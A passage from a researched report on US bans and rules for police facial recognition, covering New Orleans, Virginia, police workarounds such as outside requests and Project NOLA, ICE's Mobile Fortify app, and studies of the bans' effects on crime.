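The New Orleans City Council adopted that version on July 21, 2022 (*Completed Agenda*, 2022). Myers lists four votes in favor and two against, with Moreno absent because of COVID symptoms. Because she was absent, the council failed to pass amendments that would have required a judge's approval for each search and regular reports on the results.

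The new ordinance still forbade city police to run searches themselves, but it allowed them to request searches from others when investigating certain crimes. Police had only ever requested searches, so this restored nearly everything they had lost. The department's new policy now requires an investigator to exhaust other ways of identifying the person and then persuade a supervisor that there is reasonable suspicion. The supervisor sends the picture to a state intelligence center, where several analysts must separately agree on a match before reporting it.

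Two weeks later, the council passed some of the safeguards it had left out. It required quarterly reports on each request and barred searches in investigations of abortion or consensual sex. But it dropped the requirement for a judge's approval because the judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them. The Lens reported in *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) that a resident asked why the council had approved something the judges did not understand. The council later considered allowing live facial recognition too, according to *Project Dystopia*, an article by the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

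### Virginia trades a ban for a rulebook

Virginia's ban began as a bill that would have let police use facial recognition only if their city or county approved. The state senate changed this so that only the legislature could approve it. Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology* quotes the executive director of the state sheriffs' association, who objected that the bill would freeze police use and pointed out that the local option had allowed for public input. Government Technology reported that the final text passed the House of Delegates by 99 votes to 1 and the Senate unanimously. Unlike most state preemption, the law stopped cities from permitting a technology rather than from restricting it.

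The ban also required local police to have exclusive control of any facial recognition system approved in the future. This would have ruled out commercial services such as Clearview AI, as EPIC explained in *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021). Clearview searches a database of faces it collected from the internet.

The ban took effect on July 1, 2021, and its replacement became law on April 27, 2022. The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) allows police to use the technology for 14 purposes, including identifying a suspect, a missing person or someone too incapacitated to give a name. Police may not use it to follow an identified person through public places in real time, and they may not cite a match in an affidavit for a search or arrest warrant, although a defendant can use a match to show innocence.

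The replacement was stricter than the ban in some respects. It covered the State Police, which the ban had not. The ban stated no penalty, but under the replacement an operator who runs an unauthorized search commits a misdemeanor, and the department must dismiss anyone who does it twice. Each year, police chiefs must publish the number of searches, the types of crime and the demographics of the people searched for.

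The law's accuracy requirement is less reassuring. The software must achieve at least 98% true positives in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that evaluates these algorithms. The true positive rate measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database. The law does not limit how often the software returns a stranger when the person is absent, which is the error that gets an innocent person arrested. It also requires "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups but sets no numerical limit.

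### Vermont's exception and California's expiry date

Vermont banned police use of facial recognition in October 2020 and soon found that the ban also covered software for analyzing seized devices in child sexual exploitation cases. The legislature exempted that software in 2021 and kept the rest of the ban, according to *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, a trade group whose members include facial recognition vendors. The association also reports that Minneapolis exempted its child sex crimes unit, but the city's ordinance contains no such exemption.

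California's law was narrower from the start. Beginning in January 2020, it barred police throughout the state from using facial recognition on body camera footage. A 2022 bill to make the rule permanent failed in the state senate, and the rule expired on January 1, 2023. The bans in San Francisco and Oakland stayed in force because the state had not forbidden cities to have their own. Oregon's similar rule for body cameras, which Portland's ordinance cites, has no expiry date.

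### Why some bans ended

Rising homicide clearly contributed to the rollback of the ban in New Orleans. Virginia lawmakers also discussed recent killings in the suburbs of Washington, D.C., including those attributed to a man the press called the "shopping cart killer". But killings rose across the country in 2020 and 2021, and Portland and Minneapolis kept their bans through some of their deadliest years. A crime wave gives opponents a good opportunity to attack a ban, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

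The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. The Security Industry Association supported Virginia's replacement law and cited a poll in which 75% of Virginians considered police use appropriate. In New Orleans, business and civic groups campaigned for the repeal alongside the mayor and the police. Neither case shows that lobbying changed votes, and police had opposed bans in other cities without success. In Minneapolis, for example, the city council unanimously passed an ordinance despite the police chief's strong objections.

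Republicans also won Virginia's House of Delegates and governorship in November 2021, after the ban passed, and the House passed the replacement law a few months later. The election can't be the whole explanation either, since the replacement had sponsors from both parties and passed a Democratic Senate with 16 Democrats in favor. The Security Industry Association argues that the original ban passed quickly, with little review, at the height of the pandemic. The 99–1 vote may show only that few members had thought much about the bill.

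California's lapse is easier to explain, because the restriction had an expiry date and its supporters had to win a new vote to keep it. San Francisco's ban had no expiry date, so opponents would have had to win a vote to end it. Portland's ban on city use lasts until the council adopts a broader policy on data and privacy, but the council has no deadline for doing so.

Evidence about crime played little part in New Orleans's ban or its repeal. When Councilwoman Lesli Harris questioned a police sergeant before the repeal vote, he could not tell her how often the department had used facial recognition before the ban or with what results. The ACLU of Louisiana wrote in *ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance* that both the police and the repeal's sponsors had admitted having no evidence that it would reduce violence. The ban's supporters had no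 local figures on false matches either. If the ban was a policy experiment in Brandeis's sense, nobody had measured anything before it began, and the council ended it without a result. The reporting rules adopted with the repeal were the first serious attempt to collect evidence.

### The case for rules and the case for bans

Police and industry argue that a face match is a lead and should be judged against the alternatives. The New Orleans police superintendent compared it with publishing a suspect's picture and waiting for calls, which had led callers to name people who had nothing to do with the crime. Christian Quinn, a retired police major from Northern Virginia, testified that analysts there had used the technology in thousands of cases without a misidentification. He also said a facial comparison had helped clear a man in custody.

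Quinn's figure deserves some skepticism because officers who follow a false match and then drop it have little reason to record the mistake, and an innocent person who was briefly under suspicion may never know why. His comparison with eyewitnesses is stronger, since they also identify the wrong people and no city has banned police from using their identifications.

The other argument for rules is that banning one agency from using the technology leaves other agencies unregulated. During Virginia's ban on local police use, the State Police kept using facial recognition with no special limits. Delegate Jay Leftwich, who sponsored the House version of the replacement, asked his colleagues whether they wanted the State Police "to use it with guardrails or not". That is a good argument for extending rules to the State Police, but it doesn't explain why local police should get the technology back.

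Supporters of bans doubt that better software would be enough. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance, which helped draft the New Orleans ban, argued that the errors come from inequities in who builds these systems and whose faces they learn from, and that waiting for a fix misses the point. This argument is easier to challenge than the coalition's privacy argument, because it is partly a prediction about accuracy, and the best algorithms have improved a great deal. EPIC's *NOLA Coalition Letter Supporting FRT Ban* (2022) makes the privacy argument, which does not depend on accuracy. New Orleans had recently suffered malware attacks, and the coalition maintained that the only sure way to protect biometric data from a breach was never to collect it.

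Arnold also argued that a rule limiting searches to certain crimes works only if the department reports its searches honestly, and New Orleans police had denied for years that they were making any. A ban has some of the same weakness, because it also relies on the police to obey when nobody is watching, but it is easier to check. A single requested search proves a violation of a ban, while under Virginia's rules an auditor has to decide whether each search fell within one of 14 purposes.

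### The bans that lasted

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition stayed in the city code after voters loosened the rules on police surveillance in March 2024. The measure they passed, Proposition E, lets police adopt most new surveillance tools first and submit a policy for the supervisors' approval within a year. If the supervisors do nothing, the police can keep the tool. Portland's ban on private use was also still in its code in early 2026, and Boston, Oakland and Minneapolis have kept their bans.

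The bans that lasted have no fixed expiry date, and they allow for ordinary phones and accidental matches, so departments can tolerate them. In San Francisco and Vermont, legislators who ran into a practical problem amended the ban and kept its core. A wide margin at passage does not distinguish the lasting bans, because Virginia's ban also passed almost unanimously and did not last. Strict wording does not distinguish them either, since Oakland's severe ban and Boston's fairly permissive one have both lasted.

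How much a ban takes away from the police may matter more. Boston's police commissioner testified that his department did not use facial recognition because it was unreliable, so the ban took nothing away from the department. Departments in Northern Virginia had to give up a tool they had used in thousands of cases. Minneapolis is a partial counterexample, since its police had used searches through the county sheriff but its ban has lasted. With so few repeals, this explanation is only a plausible guess.

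### From city councils to legislatures and Congress

The local bans had some influence on the states, but the resulting state laws were usually weaker. The ACLU of Massachusetts called for a statewide moratorium when Boston passed its ban. In December 2020 the legislature instead required police to get a court order for most facial recognition searches. This set a statewide minimum and left the stricter city bans in place.

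Maine went further, prohibiting most government use of facial recognition in 2021, the year after voters in Portland, its largest city, strengthened a local ban. Maine police may still ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau for a search if they have probable cause to believe that the unidentified person committed a serious crime. Supporters of the Minneapolis ban also wanted a statewide law because the county sheriff still had the technology, the Minnesota Daily reported in *Minneapolis City Council unanimously votes yes on facial recognition technology ban*. The timing in Massachusetts and Maine is consistent with bans spreading from cities to states, although the same protests and advocacy groups were pushing both levels of government at once.

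Congress has not passed a ban. Democrats first introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in June 2020 and reintroduced it most recently in September 2026. The early versions would have barred federal agencies from using the technology until Congress authorized it, and would have withheld certain police grants from states and cities without a similar moratorium. They would also have let states and cities pass their own laws. Such an act would bind the FBI, which no city can do. It would also stop local police from getting searches from one of the main agencies they can ask.

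Local governments have meanwhile begun to target other technologies. In 2026 Tempe, Arizona, and San Diego acted against license plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing cars and let police reconstruct a driver's movements. Portland, Oregon, took up a proposal to pause its adoption of new AI tools, which would extend its approach from facial recognition to AI software in general.

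## What police did after the bans: public records, investigations and lawsuits

Police in cities with bans still work every day with agencies and companies that the bans do not cover. A neighboring department may have facial recognition software, a private camera network may offer it to individual officers, and federal agents carry it on their phones. Officers rarely mention facial recognition in their case files, so most of the evidence about these arrangements comes from lawsuits, a few mandatory reports, and emails that were leaked or released through public records requests.

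### Asking the department next door

MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had repeatedly asked police elsewhere to run suspects' photographs through facial recognition software.

San Francisco's requests came to light because the city's police department must tell the Board of Supervisors each year how it used any surveillance technology. In 2023 it disclosed five requests, all made by two officers in 2020 and 2021. The officers asked a fusion center, an office where agencies pool intelligence, to help identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases, and one of them also asked the police in Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. Brian Hofer, who runs the watchdog group Secure Justice, gave the document to the Post.

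A department spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorized them. The ordinance is ambiguous about such requests, and the department accepted the stricter reading. Internal investigators examined all five cases, but the spokesman would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone. The department faced no consequences from the city.

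Austin's city council had tried to prevent such requests. Its 2020 resolution bars city employees from using facial recognition or any information obtained from it, unless there is an imminent danger and the city manager approves. But Austin officers learned that police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles north, had an account with Clearview AI. Emails that MacMillan obtained through public records requests and from confidential sources show that Austin officers explicitly asked Leander for searches at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results, but it was not clear that Austin had asked for them.

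A single Leander officer ran most of the searches, and his name circulated among Austin police. In December 2022 an Austin detective wrote to him and said the robbery unit had made the referral, so at least some colleagues apparently treated the arrangement as normal. Another officer, after receiving a set of photos, replied, "That's him! Thank you very much". The man in the photos was later in jail awaiting trial for aggravated assault. A search also identified a 20-year-old as a suspect in an armed robbery. He says he is innocent, while prosecutors say he has the same hand tattoo as the robber.

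Austin police told MacMillan that nobody had authorized these searches and that they had begun a review. The city said it had been unaware of the complaint, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. MacMillan reported no discipline in either city.

Clearview's own rules did not stop the searches either. The company forbids police customers to share their access with other agencies. In 2023 its chief executive told customers it would restrict the feature for exporting results, but the Leander officer pasted the pictures into emails instead.

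### What departments thought their bans allowed

Austin's officers could hardly claim that their city permitted what they did, but officials in six other cities said openly that their bans still let police get information from facial recognition through outsiders. They told this to reporters for The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, who examined 17 bans in early 2021. The six cities were Boston, Northampton and Easthampton, Massachusetts; Pittsburgh; Madison, Wisconsin; and Alameda, California.

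The officials disagreed about which outside organizations' facial recognition police could use. Easthampton's police spokesman said officers could use a match from another law enforcement agency but not from a business. In Northampton, about five miles away, the police chief said officers could use either. Madison's police said they could use facial recognition that businesses provided. An assistant city manager in Alameda had testified that the FBI's software might help during a crime spree, although the city would not pay for it or seek it directly.

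Chad Marlow of the ACLU thought Northampton's chief had misread the ordinance, which forbids the city to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time. Marlow pointed out that it contains no exceptions. His reading seems more natural, since an officer who follows up a face match spends staff time on it. But when an ordinance doesn't explicitly address outside matches, the police chief interprets it first, and residents may never learn what the chief decided.

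Pittsburgh's ban explicitly exempts databases and software that another government operates. Before the vote, Councilman Ricky Burgess told his colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania. He called the bill "window dressing" but voted for it. A police spokesperson later told MacMillan that the department does not use facial recognition. If Burgess was right, the ban changed nothing, because officers could lawfully keep sending photographs to the state system.

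### Photographs that nobody asked to have searched

Police constantly circulate pictures of people they want to identify, and anyone who receives one can run it through facial recognition software without being asked. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, the FBI posted photos of rioters, and Miami's police department assigned two detectives to run the faces through Clearview.

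In 2020, San Francisco police sent out a bulletin with a photo of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion center, replied with a name it had found using facial recognition. Police said they had not asked for a search and that several officers had already recognized the man. City officials objected that the ban prevented the department from using the identification. The department told The Markup that it would not be able to use such identifications in the future.

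Chesa Boudin, then the city's district attorney, told MacMillan that he had seen evidence that police commonly used these bulletins to get searches they could deny having requested. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The fusion center's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that his staff run a facial recognition search whenever they get an identification request. If that is accurate, the practice doesn't require a conspiracy, because every bulletin that reaches the center as a request for help leads to a search, whatever the officer who sent it intended.

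Boston's officers may use such a match, but those in Oakland and Minneapolis may not. The stricter clauses work only if officers know where a match came from, and Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police can find it hard to trace their tips. Requiring officers to ask how a sender identified the suspect would make the clauses easier to enforce.

Prosecutors can also discourage the practice. Boudin said he was wary of prosecuting cases that might depend on information police obtained by violating the ban. A detective who expects that reaction has a reason to avoid getting a match that way, but only if the prosecutor would find out about the violation and care.

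### Secure Justice takes San Francisco to court

In 2024, after the Post's story, Hofer's group sued San Francisco. It accused the police of ignoring the city's surveillance law for four years, according to Government Technology's *Lawsuit Says S.F. Police Violating Facial Recognition Ban*. The group asked for an order halting facial recognition, an audit of five years of prosecutions that relied on surveillance technology, and court review of any criminal cases the police might have built with unapproved tools.

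According to the suit, the police chief told a city committee in January 2023 that his department had used technology the supervisors had not approved, and attributed this to two officers. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the department admitted to getting around the ban six times, one more than MacMillan counted. But much of the complaint concerns missing written policies, which the city requires for each surveillance tool. Secure Justice counted 42 tools without one. The missing policies make it harder for outsiders to know what the police are doing, but they don't show that all 42 tools use facial recognition.

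Hofer, who helped draft the ordinance, said the police had ignored every letter he sent asking them to correct a violation. The ordinance requires such a request before a lawsuit. His lawyer argued that a department should not escape responsibility by posting a notice and promising to do better.

### Comparing the requests with ordinary use

The five requests from San Francisco and the 13 results in Austin are minimums. MacMillan's Austin emails involve only one neighboring department, and officers may have asked others or made requests by phone. Police reports reveal little about the use of facial recognition, even where it is legal. In Miami, reports on arrested protesters said only that police had identified them through "investigative means", and their defense lawyers learned about the software from journalists. Prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants that police used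 facial recognition.

Official answers to records requests can also mislead without being false. Austin police responded to *Facial recognition audit logs/usage statistics (Austin Police Department)*, a request filed through the website MuckRock, by saying that the department had no facial recognition programs and therefore no records. A department can truthfully give that answer even if its officers get results from Leander's program.

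Still, the recorded numbers are far smaller than those from cities without bans. Miami police ran 2,500 facial recognition searches in four years, according to Biometric Update. In New York, the technology led to nearly 3,000 arrests over five and a half years, according to a 2019 Georgetown report cited by the ABA Journal. The number of searches must have been higher, since many searches lead to no arrest.

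| City | Ban on police use | Period | Recorded use | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Yes | About 4 years after the ban | 5 requests | About 1 |
| Austin | Yes | About 3½ years after the ban | 13 results | About 4 |
| Miami | No | 4 years | 2,500 searches | About 625 |
| New York | No | 5½ years | Nearly 3,000 arrests | About 545 arrests |

San Francisco has about twice as many residents as Miami. To match Miami's rate of searches per resident, its police would have needed about 1,250 searches a year, roughly a thousand times the number they reported. Hiding that many from the supervisors, defense lawyers and reporters for years would be very hard. But unrequested searches by the fusion center could add a lot to the count. If police sent the center two bulletins a week (an invented number), they would get about 100 searches a year, which is 80 times the reported rate but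 only 8% of what Miami's rate implies.

Miami is the weak point in this comparison. Its police are keen users of the technology, and one of its assistant chiefs testified about it before a Senate subcommittee. San Francisco and Austin might never have searched nearly as much, even without a ban. The right comparison is with each department's own use before its ban, but MacMillan's records begin afterward. This gap matters because s, the share of banned searches that someone else runs, depends on how much a department would have searched without a ban. For San Francisco, 100 outsourced searches put s at 8% if the department would otherwise have run 1,250 a year, but at 67% if it would have run only 150. In the earlier example, 67% was enough to make a uniform ban better than local choice.

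Judging by the types of cases, the bans in San Francisco and Austin likely prevented most routine searches, if there would have been many, but failed to stop some officers in cases they cared about. The San Francisco requests concerned robberies, stabbings and an assault, and the Austin suspects whom MacMillan describes were accused of armed robbery and of charging at someone with a knife. Police with unrestricted access use the software for much less serious crimes. In Jacksonville, Florida, they used it to identify a man who had sold $50 worth of cocaine. An officer who must ask another department for a favor, and break a city rule to do so, will probably not bother for a small drug sale.

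San Francisco's reporting requirement did more to expose the requests than the ban's enforcement provisions did. All the requests reported under it date from 2021 or earlier. The internal investigations may have persuaded officers not to make more requests, or only to avoid leaving records of them.

In April 2026 Austin's council passed the TRUST Act, which requires council approval before a city department shares surveillance data with another agency, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers*. City Cast Austin reports that the act also disallows tools that use facial recognition. The sharing rule might stop a detective from emailing a frame from a city camera to Leander, but it is less likely to cover a picture from a convenience store. The 2020 resolution already prohibited using facial recognition results, so Austin's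 problem was mainly enforcement.

### Live alerts in New Orleans

Businesses can also supply the police with face matches. The Markup reported that Rite Aid, Home Depot and Walmart have used or tested facial recognition in their stores. When Portland, Oregon, was drafting its ban on private use, the state's bankers asked for an exception so banks could give police evidence from facial recognition after robberies.

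In New Orleans, a private organization went much further and gave police live facial recognition. The city council had ended its ban in 2022 and let police request searches for certain crimes, but the law still forbade using the technology as a "surveillance tool". The ACLU article *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes Project NOLA, a camera network owned and run by a former city police officer, Bryan Lagarde. It has about 5,000 cameras, some on city property and many at private businesses, and the newer ones have facial recognition built in. When someone on its watchlist passes one of these, the system can send an instant alert.

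Project NOLA had no contract with the police department. Individual officers used it through their own phones or by calling, texting and emailing its staff. The arrangement stayed secret for two years and played a part in dozens of arrests. The police did not disclose it to the people they arrested. During that time, the department was supposed to give the council quarterly reports on its facial recognition requests. The public learned about the alerts on May 19, 2025, when The Washington Post (2025) published its investigation.

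According to Stanley, the police had paused the arrangement about a month earlier. After the story appeared, Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick promised that her department would stop anything that fell outside the ordinance. The council considered a law endorsing Project NOLA but did not adopt it, so the existing limits stayed in place.

Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, then used records requests to check whether the police had stopped. The emails he obtained showed that officers were still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025 so that Lagarde could locate suspects. On November 5, Lagarde told a detective that Kirkpatrick had visited his office and that he expected to "switch PN back on" for the department soon. He added that he had reactivated the detective's account. Wollenweber also found that the department had never ordered officers to stop using the system.

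These emails are good evidence that officers kept asking Project NOLA to find people after the pause, but weaker evidence that the automatic alerts continued, because Lagarde's remark suggests something was still switched off. Stanley acknowledges he has no proof of use after November 2025, but presumes it continued, partly because the department has not given Wollenweber any later records.

Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers who had sent the photos. The department dismissed the complaints, saying that requesting a search was not a "use" of facial recognition. On that interpretation, a rule about "use" would hardly apply to New Orleans police, who had always relied on requests. Minneapolis's ordinance avoids this problem by forbidding requests too.

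Project NOLA can also reconstruct weeks of a person's movements, whereas the searches the city regulates attach a name to one photograph. The system keeps video for 30 days, and its operators can pull up each recording in which a person appears. One officer asked for footage of a robbery suspect from before the crime, to show that he had worn a particular bag.

Private ownership made this harder to audit. Project NOLA is not subject to the open-records laws that cover government agencies, so Wollenweber could see only what had passed through the police department's email. He also found that users shared accounts and passwords, so even a complete log might not show which officer had run a search. When police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition themselves in 2001, the ACLU got their logs under the state's open-records law. The logs showed many errors and no one identified from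 the police database, and the department admitted that it had stopped using the software.

A ban on private use could restrict such a network, though nobody appears to have tested this. Portland's ban covers businesses open to the public, which would probably include stores hosting cameras like Project NOLA's. Residents of Houlton, Maine, challenged their own town under the state's ban on most government use. As part of a settlement with the residents, the town dropped its contract for Verkada cameras, which have facial recognition built in, the Dallas Observer reported. Those residents could use the law because they knew about the cameras, while the public in New Orleans did not know for two years that there was anything to challenge.

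### Mobile Fortify

Federal agents' searches in cities with bans do not count toward s, because the agents run them for their own purposes and not as a workaround for the city's police. But for residents who supported a ban so that they could walk down the street unidentified, these searches defeat much of its purpose.

Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to run facial recognition searches. An agent photographs someone with the phone, and the system compares the face with government databases and reports possible matches. The databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

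Before the app, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had limited facial recognition to ports of entry and child sexual exploitation cases, according to a Vanderbilt Law School article. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, says the app is subject to privacy oversight and strict limits on how it uses and keeps the data. But according to an internal document that the news site 404 Media obtained, people cannot decline a scan, and the department keeps the images for 15 years, even those of citizens.

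Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026 over Operation Midway Blitz, a large immigration enforcement campaign that had begun in the Chicago area the previous September. They alleged that DHS had launched the app around June 2025 and had since used it more than 100,000 times nationwide, Biometric Update reported. At the alleged rate, federal agents would match Miami's four-year total in less than a week. The national figure doesn't show how many scans took place in Chicago or in any city with a ban.

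Illinois argues in its complaint, *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), that the scanning "negates" the state's protections for biometric data. These protections are among the best known in the country and include a law on how private companies collect and store face scans and fingerprints. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Files Lawsuit Against Trump Administration* (2026) lists scanning among the practices the state wanted a court to stop.

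Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on November 30, 2026, without deciding whether the scanning was legal. She found that Illinois and Chicago lacked standing, the legal right to bring the suit, because they filed it after many of the agents had left. What remained was "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct", according to a Chicago Sun-Times report reprinted in Miller's *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (2026). The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that a feared return of agents in similar numbers in 2026 never happened, and that an appeals court had already thrown out an earlier order by Ellis limiting agents' use of force.

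Illinois and Chicago may file again by February 1, 2027. Ellis advised them to focus on policies that affect them directly and that agents are actively enforcing when they file. A claim about Mobile Fortify could meet that test if the plaintiffs can show that agents are still scanning Illinois residents and explain how the scans harm the state or city itself.

Minneapolis shows most clearly how little a city can do. Its police may not request or use a face match. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), a suit that the privacy group and three individuals filed against DHS in July, alleges that agents in the federal immigration campaign there led people who had been watching them in public back to those people's homes. In the same suit, a Minnesota woman says a Border Patrol agent stopped his car, approached her and told her he had "facial recognition". The agents who led observers home may have identified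 some of them from their license plates instead, since the complaint also describes the agents photographing plates.

The plaintiffs argue that DHS broke the federal Privacy Act by recording peaceful observers. The act restricts the records that federal agencies may keep about how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The plaintiffs also allege that the department rescinded a 2023 directive that had limited its use of facial recognition. Observers in Maine filed a class action in February 2026 alleging that agents there used phone-based tools capable of facial recognition, Biometric Update reported. Maine's ban does not bind those federal agents.

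A city ordinance cannot stop federal agents from scanning faces. Those limits would have to come from Congress, the courts or DHS. Minneapolis can bar its own officers from knowingly using what federal agents learn from a scan, which at least keeps the agents' app from replacing the county sheriff's system that city officers used before the ban. Portland's ban on private use exempts facial recognition that federal law requires, such as border checks at the airport.

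A city cannot easily find out how often ICE agents use the app within its borders, either. San Francisco's supervisors learned of five requests because they could require their own police department to report them, but they have no such power over ICE. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has sued for ICE's records on the app, as it explains in *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*.

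## Statistical studies of the bans' effects on crime and arrests

Police departments warned that banning facial recognition would leave crimes unsolved, and supporters of the bans replied that police solved very few crimes with it anyway. Hardly anyone has tested either claim. RAND's *Practical Approach to Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2025) says the benefits of police facial recognition "have yet to be measured". Only a few studies estimate what happened to crime or arrests after cities banned the technology. Others compare places that used it with places that did not.

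### Subtracting the change elsewhere

Comparing a city before and after its ban is a poor test of the ban's effect because crime and policing change everywhere for many reasons. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change over the same period in cities without a ban. The example below uses invented clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by arresting someone.

| | Year before the ban | Year after | Change |
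|---|---|---|---|
| City with a ban | 40% | 34% | −6 points |
| City without a ban | 45% | 41% | −4 points |
| Difference | | | −2 points |

The rate fell by 6 points in the city with the ban and by 4 points in the city without one, so the estimated effect of the ban is −2 points. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole 6-point drop would be attributed to the ban. The cities' different starting levels do not affect the estimate.

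The method assumes that the first city's rate would also have fallen by 4 points without a ban, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They can check whether the two cities' rates moved together in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened without the ban. If the first city also lost a fifth of its detectives that year, the −2 point difference may have nothing to do with facial recognition.

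### After the bans

Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, report a statistically significant fall in clearance rates after full bans, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a drop. The rates fell by similar amounts across races and genders. Their abstract does not give the size of the drop, which matters because a ban can't lower clearance rates by more than the searches it prevented would have raised them.

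They also argue that the uniform effect challenges the assumption that the technology is biased, but that doesn't follow from clearance rates alone. Police can clear a crime by arresting and charging the wrong person, so a ban that prevented wrongful arrests would also lower the clearance rate. A biased tool could raise clearance equally for every group while making more of its mistakes in one of them.

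Another study of the bans is an undergraduate thesis. Taliaferro (2025), in *Facing the Facts*, compared eight Massachusetts municipalities that passed bans between June 2019 and December 2021 with 285 that did not, using crimes reported to police from 2017 to 2023. The main equation is

y = β₀ + β₁·treated + β₂·post + β₃·(treated × post) + time trend + population + error

where y is the monthly number of crimes of one type per 100,000 residents. "Treated" marks the municipalities with bans and "post" the period after a ban. The coefficient β₃ is the estimated effect of the ban, the counterpart of the −2 in the invented example.

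Of the 12 crime categories, only property destruction changed significantly, even by a lenient test. It rose by 4.2 incidents a month per 100,000 residents, from an average of 10.1 in the ban cities before the bans. This is weak evidence because the test gives a false positive 10% of the time. If the bans had no effect and the categories were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 12 would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

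The other results are too imprecise to show that the bans were harmless. The estimated effect on robbery is almost exactly zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.07 to +1.04 robberies a month per 100,000 residents, and the ban cities averaged only 2.58 before their bans. The data are therefore compatible with robbery falling or rising by about 40%. Taliaferro reasonably concludes that police have little evidence that facial recognition deters crime. The thesis also recommends that police stop using it, but mostly because of harm to privacy and wrongful arrests.

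The eight bans began at different times, so no single date separates "before" from "after" for the other 285 municipalities. Taliaferro therefore also used a newer method, by the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna, that handles staggered dates better. Its results depend heavily on how the data are grouped. With monthly data, the bans appear to reduce robbery by 3.29 per 100,000, which is more than the ban cities' average robbery rate before the bans. With yearly data, they appear to increase simple assault. Neither result is statistically significant under the other groupings.

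A third test compared 14 cities around the country in the days just before and after their councils voted. Property destruction rose in comparisons spanning one to three days and fell in those spanning 14 and 30 days. Few detectives' caseloads would change the day after a vote. The thesis also gives two dates for some bans, and Springfield's are about a year apart, which would invalidate a comparison of adjacent days.

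The bans may also have changed too little for the thesis to detect an effect. The Massachusetts Department of Transportation searched its ID photos for police on request, and the ACLU obtained records of those requests. The records include requests from Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville, but none from the other four municipalities with bans. If the bans changed nothing in those four, the average effect across all eight would be about half the effect in the municipalities that lost access to these searches. Boston's requests also undercut its police commissioner's testimony that his department did not use the technology.

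In December 2020 Massachusetts passed its law requiring a court order for most facial recognition searches, so the comparison municipalities, which had no bans, also faced new limits for part of the study period. Many of these are small towns that had little in common with Boston during the pandemic, and the main equation adjusts only for population.

### After police adopted the technology

Far more cities have adopted facial recognition than have banned it, so studies of adoption have more data. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It uses a form of difference-in-differences that accounts for each city's usual level of crime and for national changes each year. Cities that adopted the technology had larger declines in homicide and felony violence than other cities, without a wider racial gap in arrests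 for violent offenses.

The declines were largest in the cities that adopted facial recognition earliest, which the study attributes to benefits that grow over time. Departments may have learned to use the software well, but early versions were poor, and Tampa's police had identified nobody from their database when they tried it in 2001. Departments that bought the software first may also have been the ones with money for cameras and crime analysts, in which case the regression could attribute the effect of all three to facial recognition. Regressions of this type can also use early adopters as the comparison for later ones, which is misleading if the technology is still reducing crime in the early adopters.

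*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,136 cities in 2016 alone. The researchers estimated how likely each city was to use facial recognition, given characteristics such as its population and police force, and then compared cities that used it with cities that were about equally likely to but did not. Cities with the technology had higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. *‘Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist’* (Ng, 2023) gives the differences for adults as 55% more arrests of Black people and 21% fewer of white people.

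Ng describes these as changes after departments started using the technology, but data from one year can show only that cities that use it differ from cities that don't. Thaddeus Johnson, the lead author, told Ng that he did not have enough data to establish a causal link.

The 55% figure is also too large to come from face matches. Suppose a department arrests 10,000 Black adults a year. If facial recognition had raised arrests by 55% to reach that total, it would account for about 3,550 of them. New York's far larger department attributed only about 545 arrests a year to the technology, across all races. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between the cities, such as a style of policing common in departments that buy surveillance tools.

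A smaller study, Gao's (2021) undergraduate thesis *A Quantitative Analysis on Impact of Facial Recognition Technology on Chicago Crime*, compared Chicago, which began using the technology in 2013, with Milwaukee. It linked the technology to less car theft but found no link with homicide or robbery. In Taliaferro's main results, car theft also fell slightly after police lost the technology. Taken literally, these results mean that both having facial recognition and banning it reduce car theft, but it is more likely that at least one result is noise.

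### Why the results conflict

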